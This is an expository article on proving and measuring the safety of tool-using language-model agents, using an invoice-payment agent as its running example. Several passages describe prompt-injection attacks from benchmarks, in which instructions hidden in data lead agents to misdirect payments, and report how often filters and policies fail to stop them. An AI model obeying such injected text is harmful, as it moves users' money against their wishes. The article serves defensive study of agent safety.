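# Worst-case and probabilistic assurance for language-model agents

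## What is being assured when a language model acts through tools?

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model (a system trained to continue text) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use such agents to repair code, serve customers and move money. An assurance argument for an agent is a reasoned case that it will not cause some specified harm. Some researchers prove a statement about the software that holds whatever the model outputs, an approach from computer security and program verification. Others run the agent many times and estimate a failure rate from the bad outcomes. Both kinds of argument can conclude that "the agent is safe", so it helps to look at what an agent does before asking what each one establishes.

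### One run, from invoice to payment

For example, an agent might pay a company's supplier invoices in 200 runs a day, each starting from one invoice. The run begins in the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. Some researchers call it a harness, including Franco and Gershenson (2026) in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the text of the invoice, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that includes a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to perform an action. Here the call names the payment tool and gives two arguments, the payee "Hartley Supplies" and the amount £84.

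No money has moved yet. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models. Ordinary code reads the request and either performs it or refuses. In the invoice agent that code makes three checks:

- The payee is on an approved list.
- The run's payments, including this one, come to at most £100.
- The day's payments, including this one, come to at most £2,000.

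If all three checks pass, the scaffold instructs the bank and adds the bank's reply to the model's prompt. If any check fails, it adds a refusal instead. It then calls the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats this until the model stops requesting actions.

A trace is the ordered record of every request and action in one run. Researchers differ on how much detail it should include. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) records each tool, its arguments and its result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) records every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model or the environment produced, because earlier text affects the model's later output. For payments, the most important distinction is between requests and actions. Franco and Gershenson count a run as unsafe as soon as the agent requests a dangerous program. By that standard, a request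 to send £5,000 to a stranger would make an invoice run unsafe even if the scaffold refused it. Software outside the model cannot prevent such a request, but it can stop the payment, so the bad event for the invoice agent has to be a payment that the scaffold executed.

The object under study is therefore the model and the scaffold together, which is how Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent. Their results also give a practical reason for studying them together. They ran one coding model, Devstral-2, ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks in each of two scaffolds. It solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other.

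### The payment that passes every check

Without a daily limit, the invoice agent could pay out £20,000 a day, over 200 runs at up to £100 each. The daily limit of £2,000 restricts it to twenty full-size payments.

The harm considered here is a payment to the wrong approved payee. Suppose the approved list includes both Hartley Supplies and Hartley Services, and the model responds to an invoice from Hartley Supplies by requesting a payment to Hartley Services. The bank pays because the payee is on the list and £84 is within both limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce agent behaviour, includes unauthorized financial transactions among the agent actions that can have irreversible effects.

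A different scaffold could catch some mistakes of this kind. He et al. formalize an airline's refund policy so that the refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, and their monitor blocks any refund that breaks the rule. A similar rule for invoices would need a trustworthy record of which supplier sent each one. The invoice agent has no such record, because the supplier's identity appears only in the invoice's free text, which the company assigned the model to read.

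### Safety properties and invariants

A safety property is a statement that some bad event never occurs in a trace. The exact definition in Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treats an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states, where a program that stops repeats its last state forever. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. A property P, which is a set of executions, is a safety property if

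σ ∉ P ⇒ there is some i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

Any execution that violates P does so within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo the violation. For example, Hartley Services still received the money even if a refund arrives the next morning.

"The day's payments never exceed £2,000" and "no payment goes to the wrong approved payee" are both safety properties. They are defined over the complete execution, including facts such as who the true supplier is. The scaffold has access to only part of this information, so it may be unable to detect a violation it is supposed to prevent.

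"Every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is instead what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property. No finite trace violates it, since the payment might still come. An agent that refuses every invoice satisfies all the safety properties above but is useless, so He and colleagues count a run as successful only if it also completes the task.

According to Alpern and Schneider, a proof of a safety property rests on an invariance argument. An invariant is a condition on the scaffold's state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Let *d* be the total paid so far that day, in pounds. At midnight *d* = 0, so *d* ≤ 2,000 holds. The scaffold executes a payment of *a* pounds only if *d* + *a* ≤ 2,000, and the new total is *d* + *a*, so the condition still holds. Refused requests and all other steps leave *d* unchanged, so the condition holds all day.

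The scaffold must check that each amount is positive. Otherwise, a request for −£500 would lower the counter, and more than £2,000 could leave the account while the counter still satisfied the invariant. He and colleagues use this condition as their example of what a payment tool should require before it runs.

The state in an invariant can also be the trace itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if the trace satisfied the specification before a tool call, it still satisfies the specification after the system adds the call. If the model produces no compliant call within a set number of attempts, the system substitutes a call that only reports an error. No rule in the specification mentions this call, so adding it cannot violate the specification.

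### Two ways to model the model

The first way to model a language model is as a set of possible outputs with no probabilities attached. The invariance argument above uses this approach, since it does not refer to how the model chooses its requests. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the model is an arbitrary computable function that takes a prompt and returns a program. The only restriction is on how deeply the returned program may nest further calls to the model. The language's type system (the rules that reject badly formed programs) still guarantees everything it did before programs could call the model.

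The second way uses the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output for a given input. On the Hartley invoice, a model might request payment to Hartley Supplies with probability 0.995 and to Hartley Services with probability 0.004, and do something else the rest of the time. (The numbers are illustrative.) *ProbGuard* (2025) extends this view to the agent and its environment together, treating them as a stochastic transition system in which actions move the system from state to state.

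Some notation makes the two resulting claims precise. Let m be the model, x the input, u the random draws the model uses in sampling, and e the behaviour of everything outside the model and the scaffold, such as the bank's server. For a given scaffold, these four determine a single trace, T(m, x, u, e). Treating the randomness as an input loses no generality because, as Franco and Gershenson point out, one can always turn an agent that samples at random into a deterministic agent that receives random bits along with its prompt. Let Bad be the set of traces in which the bad event occurs.

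The worst-case claim is "for every model, no trace is bad":

for all m, x, u and e: T(m, x, u, e) ∉ Bad.

The probabilistic claim is "for this model and this input distribution, the chance of a bad trace is at most p":

for this m, with x drawn from D, u from the model's sampling and e from E: Pr[T(m, x, u, e) ∈ Bad] ≤ p.

Here D is the distribution of inputs and E the distribution of environment behaviour.

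When the worst-case claim is true, it is much stronger than the probabilistic one. It still holds if the model is replaced, and it implies the probabilistic claim with p = 0 for any D and E. In practice, "for all e" depends on some assumption about the tools, for example that the bank pays exactly the sum the scaffold ordered. He and colleagues check each tool's result against its stated contract and abort the run on a mismatch, because a tool that breaks its contract invalidates what they proved about the agent's plan.

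The worst-case claim is false for the wrong-payee harm, though, because a model could name Hartley Services every time and the three checks would let the payments through. Unlike the daily limit, a bound on this harm depends on an assumption about the model. That leaves only the probabilistic claim, in which p is a chance per run. At p = 0.001 and 200 runs a day, the company should expect up to 0.2 wrong payments a day, or one every five days.

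Computer-security researchers tend to distrust claims of the second kind. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee that comes from training a model never to do something as "conditional and statistical". It argues that a monitor that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. This objection is strong when an attacker chooses x, because x then no longer comes from D, but much weaker when the invoices are honest and the agent merely confuses two similar names.

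### What the probability ranges over

The probabilistic claim draws three things at random, and a stated p can cover all of them or only one.

Random sampling by the model (u) is the most familiar source of randomness. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. Outputs still vary in practice when the "temperature" is set to 0, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions changes the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The number of requests that a server processes together affects that order, and the number depends on what other customers are doing.

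Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same tasks at temperature 0, and its success rate ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. Across their experiments, runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies. These rates measure coding success, not harm, but the mechanism isn't specific to coding. A company therefore cannot make p exactly 0 or 1 for its invoice agent by setting the temperature to 0.

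The choice of inputs (x) also matters, because agents with the same overall error rate can fail on different inputs. Two invoice agents might each pay the wrong approved payee in 1% of runs. One goes wrong on every invoice from a particular 1% of suppliers, those with near-identical names, while the other has a 1% chance of going wrong on any invoice. The company could fix the first agent by renaming a few entries on the approved-payee list. A change in the mix of suppliers would also change the first agent's error rate but not the second's.

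Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure this difference by splitting the variance of test results into a part between tasks (σ_b²) and a part within a task, from one trial to the next (σ_w²). With n tasks and T trials of each, the variance of the measured average is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

More trials of the same tasks shrink only the second term. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need several steps and tools, differences between questions accounted for about 30% of the variance for GPT-4o and about 63% for GPT-5, both with web search and 64 trials per question. The extent to which repeated trials can replace new inputs therefore depends on the agent as well as the test.

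The environment (e) is the source that testers most easily forget. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks fixed and changed only how much computing resource each task could use. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and part came from the agent succeeding with methods that needed more resources than the strict setting allowed. For the invoice agent, the environment includes the bank's server and the supplier directory the model can search. If the directory times out and returns only half its entries, the model may choose the only Hartley it was given, even if that is the wrong supplier.

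Mustahsan and colleagues also list the evaluation framework and the scoring function as sources of variance, which belong to the measurement rather than the agent. Somebody has to decide which payee was correct for each test invoice, and scoring mistakes will make the reported rate wrong even if the agent has not changed.

### From test results to p

Testers cannot observe the true failure rate directly, so they report an upper confidence bound. This value is computed from test results and exceeds the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated experiments, commonly 95%. The percentage describes the procedure, and a team cannot tell from its own data whether its particular bound is above the true rate.

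The usual textbook interval works poorly for rare harms. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting an average μ̂ with a margin proportional to √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(nT)), which is reasonable for success rates in the middle of the range. But if an agent made no wrong payments during testing, the estimated rate of wrong payments μ̂ is 0, so the margin is also 0, however many runs there were. A proper upper bound stays above zero and falls as the number of runs grows, and how fast it falls determines how many runs a tester needs.

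The bound covers only what the testers varied, whatever formula they use. Suppose they take 50 old invoices and run each one 20 times against a simulated bank and a complete supplier directory. The thousand runs sample the model's randomness well, but they contain 50 draws from D, all from the past, and none from E.

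## Which parts of a safety claim depend on the model?

The claim "the invoice agent pays suppliers safely" mixes statements about the scaffold with statements about the model. A team can separate them in four steps:

1. Write the claim as a property of traces, by listing the bad events in terms of payments that the scaffold executed.
2. Give each bad event its own clause. If Bad = Bad₁ ∪ … ∪ Badₖ, the whole claim holds exactly when all k clauses hold.
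3. Replace the model with one that may output anything, and look for a sequence of outputs that brings about each bad event.
4. Sort the clauses. If no sequence of outputs causes Badᵢ, clause i is a worst-case guarantee, and a proof about the scaffold can establish it. If some sequence does, clause i is a model-dependent claim.

One counterexample is enough to fail a clause, and it can be a trivial model, such as a program that prints the same payment request whatever its input. It counts even if nobody expects the real model to behave this way, because the search tests only whether the scaffold would stop such behavior.

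*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) builds this replacement into a small programming language for agents. The interpreter, the program that runs each agent, takes the model as a parameter. The security theorems, checked by the proof assistant Lean, cover every agent written in the language.

### The invoice agent, clause by clause

| Clause | A model that breaks it | Depends on the model? | Evidence that could support it |
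|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap: the day's payments total at most £2,000 | None | No | Proof about the payment check, plus tests that the bank pays what the scaffold orders |
| Approved payees: every payment goes to a payee on the list | None | No | Proof about the payment check, plus a human review of the list and of who can change it |
| Correct payee: every payment goes to the supplier that sent the invoice | One that always names Hartley Services | Yes | Error rate on invoices whose true payee a person has labelled |
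| Invoice actually owed: the company received what it is paying for | One that pays every invoice | Yes | Audit of sampled payments against orders and deliveries |
| Agent finishes the job: it pays each valid invoice by the due date | One that never requests a payment | Yes | Completion rate in tests and in use |

The daily cap and the approved-payee clause hold only if the bank pays what the scaffold orders, the model has no other route to the bank, and the model cannot edit the approved list.

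A better model would reduce wrong-payee errors, but it might not help with invoices the company does not owe. Suppose Hartley Supplies bills for a delivery that never arrived. Nothing in the invoice shows this, so a model that reads perfectly would still pay. It therefore helps to also replace the model with a perfect reader. If a clause still fails, the system needs more information rather than a better model. With access to orders and delivery notes, ordinary code could require every payment to match an unpaid order that had arrived, and the clause would then hold for any model.

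A team can also weaken a clause so that it no longer depends on the model. No scaffold can make a model pay an invoice, but a timer can put every unpaid invoice in a person's queue at 5 p.m. The claim that each invoice is either paid or in the queue by the end of the day then holds for any model, including one that does nothing and leaves 200 invoices in the queue.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report an experiment that shows this kind of split. NOMOS turns a written policy into ordinary code that checks each tool call. They tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The policy allowed payments only to payees whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history. Across 288 attacked runs with one model, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 runs (2.8%) the attacker got the agent to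 pay someone already in the history. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs (7.9%), and again no money reached the attacker. The rate of misdirected payments to known payees therefore changed with the model, while the rule enforced by the code held for both. These rates come from runs under attack, so they don't estimate how often an agent would confuse two Hartleys on honest invoices.

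Guaranteed bounds on a model's behavior can also serve as evidence for a model-dependent clause, alongside testing. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a way to compute bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property. It works on open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and explores the output distribution systematically instead of sampling from it. The method needs a deterministic program that decides whether a response has the property. For the Hartley invoice, that program is easy to write because it only compares the payee with the right answer. But each bound covers only one prompt, so the company would still have to sample invoices to learn about the rest.

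### Metere's proof for agent skills

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) makes a similar split for agent skills and proves a theorem about one side of it. A skill is a package that equips an agent for a task. It contains written instructions, usually some scripts the agent can run, and a manifest listing the capabilities the skill needs, such as reading files or contacting a network host. Metere wants a machine-checkable proof that the skill never uses a capability missing from its manifest.

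The scripts are ordinary deterministic programs. Each script p has a set of possible effects E(p), where an effect is a capability with its argument, such as network access to hosts under example.com. An analyst can work out a set that contains E(p) by reading the source code. Metere, by contrast, treats the model as an adversary that may issue any tool call at any time, and assumes only that the scaffold intercepts every call before it reaches the functions that act on the outside world.

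A session produces a trace τ, which contains every tool call the model issued and every effect the scripts produced. Write Π(τ) for the set of capabilities that appear in τ, with their arguments dropped, and D for the set in the manifest. The skill has *capability containment* in that session if

Π(τ) ⊆ D.

Metere combines three methods to establish this:

- **Static analysis of the scripts** computes a set Ê(p) that includes everything in E(p), and checks that its capabilities lie in D. Opening a file for writing, for instance, counts as a write to that path. If a script runs text as code, the analysis assumes that it could do anything, and the skill fails.
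- **A typed dispatch function** handles all tool calls from the model. Its type admits a call e only if cap(e) ∈ D, where cap(e) is the capability that e uses, so a type checker can confirm that no other call gets through.
- **Bounded model checking** searches every session up to a fixed length, about 100 calls in Metere's design, for one in which the world changes without a matching approved entry in the audit log. For longer sessions, the scaffold makes the same comparison as it runs.

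By the composition theorem, the skill has capability containment in every session if all three checks succeed and the scaffold compares the log with the world whenever it commits a batch of actions. Every effect comes from either a call by the model or a script. The dispatch function keeps the model's calls inside D, and the static analysis ensures that the scripts' effects stay inside D, so all effects are inside D. This part of the argument does not use model checking, which protects the audit log.

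In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches a web page, saves it to a cache folder and summarises it. The static analysis found that the script wrote to the cache although the manifest did not mention writing, a useful catch that a human reviewer could easily have missed. The operator then added the write to the manifest and the skill passed. Containment is always relative to the declared capabilities D, so a manifest that lists every capability would satisfy it trivially.

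### How much the theorem leaves over

In the abstract, Metere names the model's freedom to refuse to act as the only leftover. The body of the paper lists three different ones: the model may reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message to the user, the world may change between the approval of an action and its execution, and someone may pressure or trick a person into approving an action. This list does not include misuse of a capability that the manifest allows.

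Suppose the invoice agent were a skill whose manifest lists the capability `pay`. A payment to Hartley Services uses `pay`, so containment holds, even if the amount is wrong or the goods never arrived. Because Π drops the arguments, the theorem doesn't cover the daily cap or the approved list either. An operator could recover the list by declaring narrower capabilities, such as "pay Hartley Supplies" and "pay Hartley Services". But the company buys from both, so both have to be in the manifest, and containment would still hold if the agent paid the wrong one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the correct-payee and invoice-owed clauses, which address the harms a company would most worry about. The single item in the abstract corresponds only to "agent finishes the job".

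Metere gives a limit on how much a compromised model can leak through permitted calls. Each call has |D| + 1 possible outcomes, one for each capability in the manifest and one for refusal, so the limit is log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call. For a skill that can only pay, that is one bit. But the limit covers only the name of the capability, and the scaffold also has to pass the arguments to the bank. The choice among 64 approved payees alone carries six bits, and a web request with a long address could carry a paragraph of text.

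Metere's definition of containment also has a smaller problem, because its trace includes calls that the scaffold refused. A call to a forbidden capability therefore violates containment even when the dispatch function blocks it. Since the model may output any call, the theorem is false as stated. Counting only the calls that the scaffold executes fixes the theorem, as with the payments above.

The theorem assumes a static analysis that never misses an effect, but Metere's published implementation searches the scripts for text patterns, so it finds only the kinds of call that somebody listed. The implementation also model-checks by trying every sequence of calls, of which there are (|D| + 1)ᴷ for |D| capabilities and sessions of K calls. Metere considers this feasible for up to 10 capabilities and 8 calls, or about 214 million sequences. The worked example has three capabilities and 100 calls,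 which would give about 10⁶⁰ sequences. It relies instead on Z3, an automated logic solver that the default implementation leaves out.

Metere's scaffold requires a person to approve irreversible actions by an unverified skill. Once a skill has its proof, it no longer needs approval for irreversible actions that its manifest covers. Metere expects the proof to be worth the effort mainly for high-impact capabilities, including payment. For the invoice agent, a proof that the skill only ever makes payments would thus remove the person who might have noticed the wrong Hartley. Containment justifies no longer checking whether the skill will act outside its manifest, but it doesn't justify dropping the check on who gets the money. Metere states that the proofs do not replace adversarial testing, but the approval rule does not require any such testing.

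### Recording the split in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which can record a split like this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims (true-or-false statements about the system), arguments (rules that link claims to what supports them) and evidence (such as test results, proofs and expert opinion). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, because its diagrams are simpler than those of the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation.

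For the invoice agent, the top claim might be "the agent's payments pose no unacceptable risk", with the five clauses as sub-claims. A proof would support the daily-cap clause and a test report the correct-payee clause, so a reviewer could see which parts of the case rest on measurements.

The sub-claims do not imply the top claim by themselves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. They imply the seven-day limit only together with a *side-claim* that these activities follow one another without delay. With the side-claim written as W, the step is

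C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃, and W: (C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃) ⇒ C, therefore C.

The logic is trivial, but stating W explicitly lets a reviewer challenge it. Barrett and colleagues call a recorded doubt of this kind a *defeater*. An example is evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown procedure under pressure.

When a developer breaks overall risk into parts, Goemans and colleagues say a side-claim must establish that the parts include all the major risks and that risks acceptable one by one are also acceptable together. (Adding up the numbers is a separate problem, which needs a combined bound.) The invoice agent's five clauses fail the first requirement. If the agent pays Hartley Supplies £100 for an £84 invoice, the payment is under the cap, goes to an approved and correct payee, settles a real debt and arrives on time. No clause requires the payment to match the invoice amount. More evidence for the five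 clauses would not have exposed the omission, so the company has to look for missing clauses separately. Goemans and colleagues suggest standard hazard analyses and third-party assessment.

The split also shows which evidence a model update can make outdated. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model from another company, which may update it without the application owner's control. An update doesn't affect the proof supporting the daily cap, but the test report supporting the correct payee then describes a model that the company may no longer be running. The model's developer could in principle supply some of the replacement evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, on which they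 could build their own, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one. The invoice company therefore has to repeat its own tests after an update.

### Filters that are themselves models

If a team adds a second model to review each payment, the clause "the filter blocks wrong payments" depends on that model and does not belong among the clauses that hold for any model. The replacement step applies to every model in the system, including the filter, and a filter that may output anything may accept every wrong payment.

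Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, prove a theorem about pairs of AI systems in which one proposes a result and the other, a filter, accepts or rejects it. Each system is responsible for one half of the goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The theorem guarantees that the pair meets the whole goal if each system reliably meets its own half, even under attack. Somebody still has to show that the filter meets its half, and Villa and colleagues note that the filter is about as complex as the system it checks.

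In practice, the evidence for such filters is a measured attack success rate. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes this rate for two of AgentDojo's own defences from the benchmark's published logs. Attacks still succeeded 7.9% of the time against a classifier that tries to detect injected instructions, and 6.5% of the time (interval 4.0% to 9.3%) when a model chose the relevant tools before the agent started.

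It is harder to see that a safety claim depends on the model when a model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. Progent, a system that Yu and colleagues compared with theirs, can work this way, with a model generating a policy for each task. In their test, attacks succeeded in 16 of 288 runs, and 12 of those successes came from two tasks. One of the tasks was "pay the bill, like last month". The user's request did not name an account, so the policy could not restrict where the money went. The scaffold enforces the policy it is given whichever model is used, but whether that policy excludes the attacker depends on the model.

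The presence of a model doesn't always make a clause model-dependent, though. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes the common "generate-and-check" approach to program verification, in which a model proposes an invariant or a proof step and a separate verifier decides whether to accept it. If the model proposes nonsense, the verifier rejects it, so the correctness argument doesn't depend on the model. The approach works only where such a verifier can be built, which is too difficult for many questions about programs. Adding a filter to the invoice agent also doesn't weaken the daily cap, because the cap holds for every sequence of payment requests, including whatever sequence remains after the filter refuses some.

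### Claims whose wording needs a judge

A proof about traces needs a bad event that a program could recognise, such as the day's payments exceeding £2,000. Events such as "the agent made a harmful payment" or "the agent used an irrelevant document" do not meet this requirement. Villa and colleagues centre their definitions on a predicate for "correct, useful, and harmless" and state that nobody can implement it. They can still reason about the predicate, but no scaffold can check it.

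A team that announces a proof that its agent makes no harmful payments has therefore proved something else, perhaps that every payment goes to an approved payee, and then reworded the result. Logicians call this equivocation, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues list it among the fallacies that can remain in an otherwise well-constructed safety case. For the invoice agent, the ambiguous word is "authorised". The scaffold's code counts a payment as authorised if it passes three checks, while the company's accountant counts it as authorised if the company owes the money. A sub-claim that uses the scaffold's meaning cannot support a top claim that uses the accountant's.

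Even careful translations of ordinary language into checkable rules often go wrong, and Dantas and colleagues list this step among the field's open problems. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from written customer-service policies. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% for a retailer. Those checks catch rules that cannot work, but they are less helpful when a rule works but requires less than the policy does. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, one such rule allowed a calendar entry that the attacker wanted. A proof that the scaffold enforced that rule would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the entry.

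It is usually better to split the vague clause. "The agent pays no suspicious invoices" could become "the agent pays no invoice whose bank details differ from those on file", which a program can check, plus a clause about all other suspicious invoices, which people have to judge on a sample. The evidence then has to account for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers miss one suspicious invoice in ten and never raise a false alarm, a measured rate of 0.9% means a true rate of about 1%.

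## What can be proved when the model may output anything?

The invariance argument for the daily cap covered only the scaffold's counter. A full proof also has to cover the money that leaves the account, because more than £2,000 could leave while the counter still showed less.

### The daily cap, step by step

Let o₁, o₂, o₃, … be the texts that the model returns over one day, in the order in which the scaffold handles them, across all 200 runs. They can be any texts at all. Write *d* for the scaffold's counter and *w* for the pounds that have left the account on payments ordered that day. The claim is that, at every moment of the day,

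w ≤ d ≤ 2,000.

If a text requests a payment of *a* pounds, *a* is positive, and the three checks pass, the scaffold adds *a* to the counter and then orders the bank to pay *a* pounds. Otherwise it orders no payment and leaves the counter unchanged. If a text contains several requests, the scaffold treats each one as a separate text.

At midnight both *d* and *w* are 0, so the claim holds. Suppose it still holds after the first n texts, and the next one arrives. There are three cases:

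1. The text is not a payment request. It might be a search, a message to the user or nonsense. No money moves, and *d* and *w* stay the same.
2. The text is a payment request that fails a check. The scaffold refuses it, and again nothing changes.
3. The text is a payment request that passes. One of the checks was *d* + *a* ≤ 2,000, so the new counter *d*′ = *d* + *a* is at most 2,000. The bank then pays *a*, or nothing if the order fails. The new amount paid, *w*′, is therefore at most *w* + *a* ≤ *d* + *a* = *d*′.

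The claim holds after the next text in every case, so by induction it holds all day.

The text matters only in deciding which case applies. The proof does not depend on how likely the text was, what the model wrote before it or whether it makes sense. (Markov decision processes, which mix chance with free choice, also leave such choices without a probability.)

The proof depends on details of the scaffold. Suppose two runs each request £50 when the counter stands at £1,950. If both read the counter before either updates it, both requests pass and a total of £2,050 leaves the account. The scaffold must therefore check and update the counter in a single uninterrupted operation.

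The scaffold also has to update the counter before it contacts the bank. If it paid first and then crashed, the counter would not show the payment. The drawback is that a failed £84 payment still uses up £84 of the day's cap. The scaffold can't safely give that back after a timeout, because the bank may have received the payment request.

### Why the result survives a new model

In the notation T(m, x, u, e), the model, the invoice and the random draws reach the payment code only through the sequence of texts. The proof covers every such sequence, so it still holds if the model is replaced, someone rewrites the prompt, or a supplier hides "pay £5,000 to this account" in an invoice. Even an attacker who has read the scaffold's source code and controls every word of the model's output cannot exceed the cap.

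A change to the scaffold, however, can invalidate the proof. Suppose the company adds a tool that amends the amount of an earlier payment. The proof now needs a fourth case, and the claim is false unless the new tool also checks and raises the counter. Prompt changes and tool changes often ship together, so the company has to check whether each update changes the tools.

### Proofs that the agent supplies

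The invoice scaffold can calculate whether *d* + *a* ≤ 2,000. Other limits are harder to check before a call, such as a requirement that the account still cover every bill due this month, whatever order customers pay in. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) leave this work to the agent, which must supply a mathematical proof with each tool call. A program called the Airlock writes out the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof and performs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent is given the job of finding the proof because a proof can be easy to check even when it is hard to find.

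A contract contains a condition C on the state, which records whatever the contract concerns, such as the money spent so far. It also describes each tool by a relation R, where R(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through or end in state s′. The agent sees only part of the state, the view v. To make a call, it has to prove that for every state s that matches v and satisfies C,

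some s′ satisfies R(i, s, s′), and every s′ with R(i, s, s′) satisfies C.

The first half matters because a call that the description doesn't cover would otherwise pass automatically.

For the daily cap, C is *d* ≤ 2,000, and a payment of *a* either leaves the counter at *d* or raises it to *d* + *a*. If the agent can see *d*, it has to prove *d* + *a* ≤ 2,000, which the scaffold already checks. If the view hides *d*, the agent has to prove this for every *d* up to 2,000. That is false for any positive payment, so the agent could never pay anyone.

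The state can also change while the agent writes its proof. The agent therefore specifies how many of the Airlock's own control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must hold for every state those steps could lead to.

The main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- **Sound checking:** if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
- **Coverage:** each tool's description includes every state that the real system can reach during a call. This includes half-finished payments and changes that outsiders make.
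- **Control:** the Airlock's own routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and it keeps C true between the agent's calls, if necessary by ending the contract.
- **Execution integrity:** the Airlock performs one operation at a time, and it runs a call only after checking a proof for that exact call.

Under these assumptions, C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is again by induction. Suppose C holds when an operation begins. If the operation is the Airlock's own routine, C stays true by the control and coverage assumptions. If it is the agent's call, the checker has accepted a proof, so every state in the tool's description satisfies C, and by coverage the system can reach only those states.

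Coverage matters most. The proof checker is a small program that many people use, and anyone can inspect the Airlock's code if it is public, but coverage is a claim about the bank and everyone else who can act during a call. Ciliberto and colleagues note after the theorem that coverage concerns every state execution can reach, including through outside interactions.

Suppose the bank charges a £1 fee per payment and the tool's description omits it. If the contract's state includes the bank's own total for the day, an £84 payment moves that total by £85. The description doesn't allow this, so coverage fails. If the state includes only the scaffold's counter, coverage and the theorem both hold, but twenty payments of £100 take £2,020 out of the account.

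Ciliberto and colleagues add two more assumptions to draw conclusions about actual spending from the records. Fidelity means that the state remains a correct description of the world, and adequacy means that any world matching a compliant state is safe in the intended sense. With the fee, the counter is no longer a correct upper bound on spending, so fidelity fails.

Coverage can also depend on the agent. If the agent could log in to the bank directly, the states reachable during a call would include the results of anything it did there. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require isolation, for example a sandbox with no access to the bank's credentials and no network access except to the model's provider, where the contract allows it. They prove that, under isolation, establishing coverage and fidelity with no agent running establishes them for every agent.

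### Influence from untrusted text

A spending cap does not limit who decides how the money is spent. Instructions in a malicious invoice could determine every payment while keeping the total within £2,000 a day. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each piece of data with its source and carrying the labels through every computation.

In this setting, researchers prove noninterference, which means that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted results. Noninterference is not a safety property, because a single trace cannot show a violation. A payment to Hartley Services looks the same whether the company's instructions or a hostile invoice led to it, so detecting the invoice's influence requires comparing runs with two different invoices.

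Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a version of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, the agent programming language described above. Each conversation with the model has its own label. For example, once an untrusted invoice enters a conversation, all the model's later replies in it are labelled untrusted. A program can avoid this by reading the invoice in a separate conversation that it then discards. A payment tool can also refuse any payee with an untrusted label.

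The language model is an unspecified function that gives the probability of each response r to a conversation c. The only requirement is that these probabilities add up to at most 1 for each c. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its responses. If a program calls the model twice and the responses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the run has probability 0.45. The probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that end in it. Runs that never finish, or that a label check stops, produce no result, so the probabilities of all results can add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call the difference the probability of non-termination.

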